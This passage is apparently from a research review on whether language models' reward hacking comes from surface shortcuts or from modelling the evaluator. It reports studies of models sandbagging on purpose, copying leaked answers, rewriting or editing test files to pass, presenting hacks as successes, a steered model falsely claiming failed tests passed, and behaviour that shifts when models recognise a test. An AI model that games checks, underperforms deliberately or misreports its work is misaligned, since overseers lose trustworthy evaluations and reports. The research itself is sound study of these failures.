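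Saved copies of the Olmo models show when the signal develops. The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the pretrained models, and it improved after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training on example responses. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of responses with some sign of awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% at that stage. The probe's direction hardly changed afterwards, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages. Pretraining on text that includes benchmarks may be enough to create the distinction, and fine-tuning may make it easier to express.

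Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions tests far more often than earlier Claude models. According to its September 2025 system card from Anthropic, refusals or remarks about being tested appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In the UK AI Security Institute's own scenarios, an early version mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time without prompting, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it directly to classify scenarios as tests or real use, it did about as well as the earlier models, so a higher rate of remarks doesn't necessarily mean better recognition.

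### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, weakening that recognition should make it behave worse. Anthropic tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by steering against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real scenario.

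The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed. The table shows the results for the honeypots and two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentions of a test before steering | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
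| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against ten random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same result. The increase on research sabotage is much weaker evidence because it amounts to one or a few of 50 trials.

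In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed one of the directions, the model deleted them. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that unverbalised awareness contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion, so the intervention might have damaged its judgement instead.

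An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, which in some cases raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. The final version always stayed below that rate. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

The researchers also checked whether four of the features predicted behaviour without any intervention. They took ten of the earlier version's responses to each honeypot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, stronger activation was weakly correlated with better behaviour. The correlation was weaker still when they measured the features on the prompts alone. The features therefore explain only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

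Anthropic points out that none of this requires strategic deception, since recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. It also doesn't require the model to represent what a grader would accept. "Fake or suspicious content" describes the scenario, not the person or program scoring it, and a model could become more careful around such content without representing a score.

The effect also varies between models. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, steering Llama *towards* evaluation made harmful requests succeed 7.5 percentage points more often. A statement that a grader would assess the response had the opposite effect, lowering compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average across 35 models. A statement that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. The similar effects of these two statements suggest that models weren't simply behaving better when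 watched. Perhaps both statements make the request seem more serious.

### What a probe has to rule out

Each of these alternatives could produce an accurate probe for "evaluation" in a model that doesn't represent being tested:

| What the probe might detect | How to check |
|---|---|
| Layout | Include tests in ordinary language and real requests in benchmark layout |
| The source of the prompts, or the style of a rewriting model | Test the probe on sources it wasn't trained on, and have the same model rewrite both kinds of prompt |
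| Words such as "test" and "evaluator" | Include real requests that use them, such as a teacher asking for help with an exam |
| A property that the model couldn't connect with testing | Use prompts that contain enough information to tell a test from real use |

If a probe passes these checks, the next step is to intervene. The intervention should change behaviour other than the model's answer to "is this a test?", and random vectors of the same strength shouldn't reproduce that change in either direction.

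Even then, the result would be evidence that the model represents a test, not an evaluator. To find out whether it represents an evaluator, a researcher should make every prompt an obvious test and vary only the grader's standard. They would then check whether the activations predict which solutions each grader will accept, including wrong solutions that would pass.

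## Cases that fit neither description

A model that follows an instruction to do badly on a test is trying to get answers wrong, so its errors aren't ordinary shortcut errors. But it still needs a way to choose wrong answers, and it might answer E every time. That rule ignores the questions, but the model uses it in order to do badly on the test, so it is hard to classify the answers as driven by a cue or by a prediction of the grader.

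### Models told to underperform

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging", and it could make a test of dangerous abilities falsely reassuring. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) examined how three small models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, respond when prompted to sandbag. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, labelled A to J. It answered them both honestly and when told to underperform, in each case with the options in their original order and in a rotated order. The rotation moved all ten options by the same random number of places, so each option got a new letter but mostly kept the same neighbours.

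Only Llama clearly complied. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while the other two models lost less than three points. Llama's answers clustered on three letters and stayed there when the options moved:

| Llama 3 8B, told to underperform | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 51.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Rotated order | 49.9% | 17.5% | 12.8% |

With the rotated order, Llama was right 72.1% of the time when the correct option was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A. The instruction to do badly therefore raised its score on questions whose answer was E.

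The results for individual questions are less clear. Cacioli decided in advance that position would count as the explanation if Llama gave the same letter in both orders at least half the time. It did so on 37.3% of questions, and on 19.7% its answer moved with the option's text, so the planned test was inconclusive. Two independent draws from the distributions in the table would give the same letter about 31% of the time and follow the text about 8% of the time. The observed 19.7% is far above 8%, so the content of the options still affected the choice. Llama's accuracy also suggests this, because a purely positional rule would score about 10%.

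Cacioli warns that the design can't separate the effects of letter and position, since E was always the fifth option. Most studies of ordinary position bias have the same problem. The clustering also comes from only one compressed model, tested with a very explicit prompt.

A model that knows the answers could score below chance by avoiding the right option. Clinicians sometimes use this pattern to detect people who fake memory problems. Cacioli's earlier pilot, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), looked for it in the same three models across four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell significantly below chance (10%) when the models were told to "deliberately underperform". When told to pick the least likely option, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12.0% and Phi between 3.0% and 8.4%. Both models could avoid right answers, but the general instruction to underperform didn't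 lead them to do it. Llama followed the general instruction but didn't score below chance under any of the prompts.

Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, then varied the instruction. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Most common letter | Correlation between difficulty and success |
|---|---|---|---|
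| Answer honestly | 38.4% | B, 14.4% | – |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% | G, 23.2% | −0.57 |
| Underperform | 21.7% | E, 49.6% | −0.37 |
| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% | I, 35.5% | −0.17 |
| Find the right answer, then pick another | 9.9% | I, 99.9% | +0.07 |

The last column gives the correlation between the model's success on each question and how hard it found the question when answering honestly. A negative number means that it still tended to succeed where it had succeeded before. Cacioli treats this as a sign that the model was engaging with the content. It isn't a sign of skilful avoidance, though, because a model that recognised right answers and avoided them would fail most often on the questions it knew, which would make the correlation positive. Llama's knowledge of the answer seems to have still influenced its choices despite its preference for certain letters,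 rather than helped it fail.

The two-step instruction in the last row mentions the right answer most directly, yet the response hardly depended on the question. Llama also answered I every time when the prompt gave the answer format but no question. Llama 3.1 8B chose I on 87.4% of questions under the same instruction. Cacioli tested only one two-step instruction, so its wording may matter as much as its complexity.

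Much larger models can avoid right answers. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer four-option reasoning questions at a set percentage of their ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.8% normally, 98.0% when asked for 60% of its ability, 22.4% when asked for 40% and 1.2% when asked for 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 1.2%. Both models were poor at hitting the requested score. However, always choosing the same letter would score about 25%, so a score of 1.2% means the models identified the right option almost every time and chose another.

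There is little evidence about the mechanism. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) analysed how attention heads' activations form networks, and found consistent differences between honest and underperforming conditions in several model architectures. These differences could come from the aim to fail, from the rule that picks the wrong answer, or from both.

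### Copying a leaked answer

A model can also earn a high score by copying an answer left in the prompt. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, studied this by training models on maths problems with the correct answer placed at the start, where it looked like the problem's number. One prompt began "0. A horse stands at the corner of a chessboard" and asked for the most carrots the horse could earn. In its written reasoning, the trained model arrived at 2 carrots, then concluded that the answer was 0 without ever mentioning the number at the start.

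To confirm that a response depended on the hint, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. In practice, a developer may not know where the hint is, so they also built a test that doesn't need this information. It is called TRACE and relies on the idea that copying takes less reasoning than solving:

1. Cut the model's written reasoning off at several points.
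2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, several times.
3. Record the average reward at each point and plot it against the share of the reasoning kept.
4. Compute the area under the curve. A large area means that the model could earn the reward early.

With invented numbers and straight lines between the points, a model that solves the problem and one that copies the answer might look like this:

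| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.28** |
| Copying | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.98** |

A response counts as a hack if its area exceeds the model's average before training. In one maths experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, where 1 means no missed hacks and no false alarms. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On coding problems, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1. Sorting responses by TRACE score also helped another model identify the planted hint, although its instructions had already said that hacked questions typically begin with a hint.

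TRACE measures how soon the reward becomes available, and early availability isn't always a sign of cheating. Easy questions also produce a large area, as do questions whose answers the model can guess from a list of options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that the threshold becomes less sensitive if the original model was already copying hints.

A model can copy a hint without modelling the grader. The rule "the first number is the answer" would be enough, and that is an ordinary heuristic shortcut. The wrong-hint check shows that the model used the number, but not whether it treated the number as the correct answer or as the answer the grader wanted. For the original hints, the two answers were the same, so the experiment doesn't test the separation condition for evaluator modelling.

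A second loophole in the same study does separate them. The grader accepted the right answer or any negative number, and one trained model worked out that the answer was 22 and submitted −22. The minus sign helps only because the grader is faulty, so the behaviour fits the grader very closely. But a habit of adding a minus sign, which training had rewarded, would produce the same behaviour. The adjustment test would help here. Researchers would tell the trained model that the grader now rejects negative numbers and see whether the minus signs disappear.

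The copying was easier to detect when the loophole was harder to exploit. When the researchers disguised the number 12 as "3x3+3", models took longer to learn the exploit but eventually earned almost the full reward. The 72-billion-parameter reader detected the copying more easily because the models had to write out the calculation.

### Cheating after repeated failure

In the maths experiments, models learned their exploits through training. An agent can also begin a task honestly and start cheating after many failed attempts. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal state behind this change in Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B.

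The researchers had each model write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup. The work went well in some stories and badly in others. The prompt prohibited emotional language and any direct statement of how the work was going, and no story involved cheating. The researchers subtracted the average activation for stories where the work went well from the average for stories where it went badly. This gave a "task badness" direction, from which they removed variation found in neutral dialogues.

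The direction tracks failure on coding tasks too. When a prompt told Qwen that its fix had failed the tests for the *N*th time and that the run had taken *M* seconds, the activation along the direction rose with *N*, up to about ten failures. The activation didn't rise in the same way with *M*, so it wasn't just a response to larger numbers.

The main experiments used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before Qwen first edited a test file, its task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the residual stream vector. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2% over the matching turns. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the typical level at some point.

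Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then subtracted the direction while Qwen worked on a task where it normally cheated in 97% of runs. At strengths of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 times the residual stream's length, the rate fell to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. Adding the direction on a second task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. They also compared it with other directions, each subtracted at a strength of 0.25 on the first task:

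| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | Unchanged |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

The nostalgia result suggests that part of the decrease could come from any strong emotional push, but task badness had a much larger effect. At this strength, Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests. It kept trying honest fixes for longer, and in the runs where it cheated, the median turn of the first cheat was 62 instead of 45.

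The strongest setting eliminated cheating, but only because Qwen no longer treated failed tests as failures, so nothing prompted it to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly claimed that a test had passed right after receiving a message that it had failed. Steering results in general can mislead in this way, since the cheating rate alone would make this setting look like the best one. Even the moderate settings were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack, so the natural rise may account for only a small part of the behaviour.

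The other models gave weaker results. In GPT-OSS, hacking runs and honest failures had similar levels of task badness. Subtracting the direction cut hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%, but subtracting one of two random directions cut it even more, apparently by making the model reason for longer. In Gemma, subtracting the direction lowered cheating on one ImpossibleBench task from 42% to 20%. It had no clear effect on a business-writing task where copying a competitor's file counted as cheating, perhaps because the instructions didn't clearly forbid copying.

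Task badness seems to affect whether Qwen gives up on honest attempts. It isn't a surface cue to an answer, because a message about a failed test can raise it without indicating what to submit, and many runs with the same failures stay honest. It isn't a prediction of the grader either, since it comes from stories about work that mostly had no grader. To cheat successfully, Qwen must also know that editing the test will make it pass, and this knowledge could involve evaluator modelling.

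After Qwen edited the tests, its task badness fell to 0.8%, close to the level in runs on a solvable version of the task. The underlying problem was still unsolved, so the state may follow the visible test result rather than real progress. If so, it is a reaction to the grader's output rather than a prediction of what the grader will accept.

### What agents write about a shortcut

When a model writes openly about its exploit, the text might seem to reveal which kind of process produced it. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, provide a large set of such cases. They gave seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, machine-learning tasks in which a planted shortcut raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and its target value is

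*y* = a part predictable from the features + an offset for the entity + noise.

The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can recover the offset by averaging an entity's known values. The hidden data has new entities, for which this doesn't work.

Two AI judges agreed that 681 of 1,258 runs ended in reward hacking. A third model then classified what the agents had written in those 681 runs:

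| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only general concerns, such as overfitting | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Wrote no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The largest group is ambiguous. Averaging an entity's past values is sound practice if the same entities will appear again, so an agent that reports it as a success may believe it has done the task well, like the student who thinks long essays are better. The 113 runs in which the agent raised doubts about validity are better evidence that it distinguished a high score from a good solution, but an agent could add such a warning afterwards without having used that distinction to choose its method.

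The prompt also influences what agents write. Prasad and colleagues repeated the tasks with an added rule against leakage and similar shortcuts. In 238 pairs of runs, the agent hacked both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of these runs that questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, and the share that presented it as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. The rule lowered the overall hacking rate by about six points, but these pairs can't show that effect because they include only agents that kept hacking. They do show that an agent's description of a hack can change while the hacking continues. An agent's failure to mention a shortcut is equally hard to interpret, since the models that copied hidden maths answers didn't mention them either.

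### Aim, information and means

A model can favor one answer position without being instructed to fail. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a smaller model's answers, then amplified the resulting weight change to lower its score. At high amplification, up to 97% of its new errors fell on the letter D. In two Llama models, they fell mostly on A. Much of the effect came from a nearly constant increase in one letter's logit, and subtracting the average shift raised Qwen's accuracy on held-out questions from 52.6% to 73.2%. Llama 3 8B's preference for E looks similar, but it followed an explicit request to underperform. A cluster of answers on one letter is therefore poor evidence of a model's goal.

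A model's aim can also fail to affect its answer. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports responses in which a model writes that it intends to underperform but then submits the correct option.

The distinction between cues and evaluator modelling still works if it applies only to the information that determines the output. The distinction doesn't specify the model's aim, which can come from an instruction, from training or from a state such as task badness. It also doesn't specify the means, since a model that predicts a grader perfectly might still satisfy that grader with a crude rule, such as adding a minus sign to every answer.

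Each part therefore needs its own test. Changing the instruction while keeping the questions fixed tests the aim of a model told to underperform. Reversing the labels under the same instruction tests the rule that picks the answer letter. The adjustment test covers the third part, the model's use of information about the grader.

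## Whether shortcut circuits and evaluator modelling differ in structure

Suppose a model answers "oxygen" to a question whose right answer is carbon dioxide. It might have relied on a word that usually appears in right answers, or it might have inferred that the grader makes a particular mistake. Both routes give the same output, but a researcher could tell them apart if they had different structures inside the model.

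### Five possible markers

A structural difference could show up in at least five measurable properties:

| Marker | What to measure | Expected for a cue | Expected for evaluator modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Layers whose components have the most causal effect on the answer | Early | Late |
| Number of components | Size of the smallest circuit that reproduces the answer | Small | Larger |
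| Use of the input | Share of token positions where patching changes the answer | A few positions | Much of the prompt |
| Separate estimate of correctness | Whether signals for "right" and "accepted" can change independently, and which one the output follows | No separate signal for "accepted" | The output follows "accepted" |
| Response to a new evaluator | Change in the output when only the information about the evaluator changes | None | The output changes to suit the new evaluator |

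A circuit's depth, number of components and use of the input describe its shape. Whether it estimates correctness separately and how it responds to a new evaluator are facts about what it computes. These two properties match the separation and adjustment conditions for evaluator modelling.

The case for a structural difference is a short argument:

1. A shortcut runs through a few components that read a local cue.
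2. Evaluator modelling needs additional representations, of what the evaluator accepts and of how that differs from the right answer.
3. A researcher can therefore tell the two apart inside the model.

Shortcut circuits and evaluator modelling plausibly differ in structure. A model needs to detect only one name to link an actor to bad reviews, whereas it needs information about the task, the program and the tests to predict that a wrong program will pass a flawed test suite. But both premises have exceptions, and they don't establish the conclusion on their own.

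### Are shortcuts small and local?

Depth doesn't distinguish shortcut circuits from evaluator modelling. The heads that match repeated words in BERT are in layers 2 to 4, while the label heads that read actors' names in GPT-2 are in layers 10 and 11. Both models have 12 layers, so these two shortcuts depend on heads near opposite ends of the network. The PRIME directions first became clear at layers 22 to 34 of a 48-layer model, a relative depth between those of the two shortcuts.

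The depth of a circuit also depends on how researchers look for it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used two methods related to edge attribution patching. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs, while relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that distributes credit for the answer layer by layer. EAP-IG selected more components from early layers than relevance patching did. A difference in depth between two studies could therefore come from their methods.

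Component counts have similar problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must produce D. The researchers used ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three. In the largest model, the circuits kept 3.2% of the connections when the words were relatively rare and 2.5% when they were very common, although the task was the same.

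Shortcuts aren't always small or local. In GPT-2, the actor shortcut spanned more components when the planted name was rare. The word-overlap rule compares words across two whole sentences, and recognising a telltale option in a law exam seems to require some legal knowledge.

Information about an evaluator can also be local to a small part of the input. In the experiment that rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers, a change at a single token was enough to shift its answers. An intervention can target that token as narrowly as it can target an actor's name. For information about either the question or the grader, how much of the input matters seems to depend on where that information is.

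### What evaluator modelling adds

By definition, evaluator modelling needs a representation of what the evaluator accepts, but it is harder to use that representation to distinguish evaluator modelling from shortcut circuits by structure.

Finding an estimate of correctness inside a model doesn't show that the output depends on it, because a model that uses a shortcut can contain information about the right answer without using it, as BERT did on HANS. A researcher would have to change the signals for "right" and "accepted" separately and see which change affects the output.

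A model's representation of the evaluator may start from a surface cue. The model could recognise a grader from the layout of a benchmark question or the word "tests", which an attention head could read much as a label head reads a name. The early part of the circuit would then look like a shortcut, even if later components predicted what the grader would accept.

Repeated training could make the distinction between shortcuts and evaluator modelling even less clear. If a model always sees the phrase "hidden tests" when the grader checks only the first test, it could learn this as a fact about the grader, or it could just learn to write a certain kind of program after that phrase. The output would be the same. A model might even learn the fact first and later write that kind of program out of habit. This is conjecture, but if it is right, evaluator modelling and shortcuts may be stages in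 learning one behaviour.

Changing the description of the grader is a better test, but a model can pass it with memorised rules. If training included graders that prefer long answers and others that prefer short ones, the model could link each description to a style of writing. A grader with an unfamiliar standard, such as accepting only answers with exactly two examples, would show whether the model can work out what a new evaluator wants.

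### Shortcut, deception and evaluation-awareness directions

Wu and Tang (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They measured three possible correlates of reward hacking in the same two models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, while training them with reinforcement learning on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems.

A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models also had permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested doing so. Rewriting it let them pass without solving the problem.

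Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds:

1. For about the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with statements that simply printed a success message.

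The return to hacking depended on how much reward the models could earn by solving problems. On easy and medium problems, Phi never returned to it, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking.

To find the three directions, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each concept, all about subjects other than coding:

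| Direction | One sentence in the pair | The other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Raise the score without doing the job, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything | Do the job properly, because that is what the score is for |
| Deception | Hide one's intentions, or make flawed work look correct | Be open and do the work well |
| Evaluation awareness | Treat the situation as a test and perform for an observer | Treat it as an ordinary problem |

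They computed each direction from 60 of the pairs by averaging the difference in last-token activations between the two sentences, at 60–75% of the model's depth. Each direction correctly ordered all 20 held-out pairs. The directions hardly changed during reinforcement learning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between those in the original and trained models.

The shortcut direction tracked hacking best. In both models, its average score rose with the hacking rate, and the score stayed level in a comparison run where the models couldn't rewrite the tests. It separated hacks from other answers with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51–0.57 for control directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose only slightly, and its values for hacks and other answers overlapped a lot. The evaluation awareness score rose moderately in Phi and stayed mostly flat in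 Llama.

Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a strategy that takes the evaluator into account. Their example sentences make this doubtful. By "shortcut" they mean a tendency to pursue easy but illegitimate solutions, not reliance on a spurious cue such as an actor's name. In one pair, both sentences describe an evaluator that checks for certain keywords, but the first proposes including the keywords whatever the content, while the second proposes writing something that is actually safe. The "shortcut" direction is therefore about exploiting a flawed measure of success, which is closer to evaluator modelling than to a heuristic shortcut.

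Both sentences in these pairs say what the evaluator checks, so subtracting one activation from the other should largely cancel that information and leave mainly the intention to exploit it. The resulting direction is therefore still not one for predicting what an evaluator accepts. The experiment suggests that this intention is more closely linked to hacking than awareness of being tested is. It doesn't show whether hacking and a cue-based error have different structures, because none of the three directions represents such a cue.

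The high AUROC may also partly reflect what the model has already written. Wu and Tang say their training score comes from the last token of the prompt, but the activation there would be identical for every answer to the same problem, so it couldn't separate hacks from honest attempts at that problem. The scores presumably come from the end of the answer, after the model has rewritten the tests. The direction may therefore detect a finished hack rather than an earlier decision to write one.

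### Using the direction to reduce hacking

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score *z*, measured relative to other answers to the same problem, to reduce the reward in training. For answers with an above-average score,

new reward = reward × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−*z*))).

They set α to 2, so an answer that earns the full 3.5 points but has a shortcut score of *z* = 1 receives 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. At this setting, any above-average shortcut score turns a positive reward negative.

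These are the results after training, in per cent. The researchers measured the share of problems solved without letting the models rewrite the tests:

| | Phi, hacking | Phi, solved | Llama, hacking | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
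| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

The penalty also reduced hacking in two Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% at 4 billion parameters and from 75.2% to 16.0% at 8 billion. It is clearly useful, but its success is only weak evidence about mechanism, because penalising any reliable sign of hacking should discourage it. The AI judge, which read only the models' answers, had an effect almost as large.

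Removing the direction, the more direct causal test, lowered hacking by 27.6 points in Phi and 25.5 in Llama. The direction may therefore contribute to hacking, but most of the hacking remained. Wu and Tang compared this intervention with other ways of reducing hacking, but not with removing a random direction of the same size.

### Overlap between circuits

Even if a cue and a grader's flaw led to different computations, the two circuits could share most of their components. Researchers often measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components in both circuits. For two circuits of 100 components each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72, and 0.23 means about 37.

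Li and Subramani found an average index of 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks when both were extracted with EAP-IG, but only 0.23 between circuits for the same task when one was extracted with EAP-IG and the other with relevance patching. Comparing a shortcut circuit from one study with an evaluator circuit from another could therefore easily reflect the difference in methods more than the difference in behaviour.

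The components also weren't specific to particular tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. The six tasks included addition, science questions and a multiple-choice colour task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Finding the same components in a shortcut and in evaluator modelling would therefore be unsurprising and wouldn't show that the two work the same way.

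The results differ for individual neurons in the MLP layers. Removing a task's own neurons reduced performance by about 29 points more than removing another task's. But the neurons varied from example to example. Those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. Whether the circuits for two behaviours look shared or separate can therefore depend on whether researchers examine neurons or whole components.

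Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, recommend comparing circuits by testing their function instead of relying on their overlap. They ran circuits from GPT-2 small on each other's tasks. One task was to name the country given its capital, as in "Tirana, the capital of", and another was to name the category a word belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other". The circuits for these two tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reproduced 61% of the behaviour on the capital task, but the capital circuit reproduced only 20% on the category task.

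The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with performance on the other task (0.86). Hanna and colleagues found that overlap is informative when it is very low or very high, but of little use when it is moderate. The overlap between shortcut and evaluator-modelling circuits could well be moderate.

### Different circuits for one computation

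Conversely, two different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixed sample. Circuits from different ranges had different connections, which made it seem that the models process rare and common words differently.

To check this, the researchers added the connections found only in one range's circuits to a core shared by all the circuits. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on words from the same range and by 73.3 points on words from the other ranges, so the supposedly specialised connections were almost equally useful across ranges. Even circuits from repeated extractions on the same range could share as few as 21% of their connections, yet they performed almost identically on each other's test data.

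A positive control showed that the same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components, and the tests found that the circuits differed in both their connections and their behaviour.

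*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that circuits from variants of a single task often worked poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that the differences between them matter. Circuits with different components may or may not compute different things, so each pair needs its own test.

Other work suggests that the ambiguity is widespread. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in very small networks that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that large models should have many such alternative circuits. The number of possible sets of connections grows so quickly with model size that some very different sets produce nearly the same final vector. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences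 between these vectors don't change the output.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This could make shortcuts especially hard to identify if models tend to rely on them when confidence is low, though the study compared confidence levels rather than shortcuts.

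Ablating a late attention head could understate its normal role, because other components can compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall can make another increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual heads from Pythia-1B and found that the model compensated, often incompletely, for the loss of many heads in later layers. If evaluator modelling used mostly late components, ablation might therefore make it seem weaker or more spread out than a shortcut that starts early.

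### Why the existing results can't be compared

The main studies of the two kinds of process differ in almost every respect:

| | Model | Training | What the researchers found | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Bhaskar and colleagues) | BERT | Labelled examples | Attention heads, by pruning | One label |
| Actors' names (Eshuijs and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Labelled examples | Attention heads and MLP layers, by path patching | One letter |
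| PRIME (Beigi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Reinforcement learning | Three directions | A program |
| Hacking by rewriting tests (Wu and Tang) | Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 3B | Reinforcement learning | Three directions | A program |

Many heads and MLP layers can write to one direction, and one head can write to many directions, so the three PRIME directions don't show how many components evaluator modelling uses. The layer where a probe first detects a signal may also be well after the components that produced it.

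The decision to exploit a test is also harder to trace than a label. A researcher can trace a label through the logit difference at one position, but that decision could influence any of the many tokens in a program.

Even two circuits can have scores that can't be compared directly, because some researchers keep every outgoing connection from the selected components, while others keep only the connections that their method selected. In the copying task, keeping every outgoing connection raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by up to 85 points. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for analysing reward models, reports that in two such models a component's direct contribution to the score didn't predict its causal importance. A list of components based on direct contributions, like the one for GPT-2's preference for the letter A, may therefore differ from a list based on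 patching.

### A matched experiment

A fair comparison would use one model, one task and one wrong answer, and vary only the reason the model gives that answer. No published study appears to have done this as of October 2026, but the positive control in the copying study is a good starting point.

The question could be the earlier one about the gas that plants take in, with the options A, oxygen; B, carbon dioxide; C, nitrogen; and D, helium. Every prompt would also contain the word "typically" and a short record of how a grader marked earlier answers. The researchers would train the model on many questions of this type, so that it learned two things:

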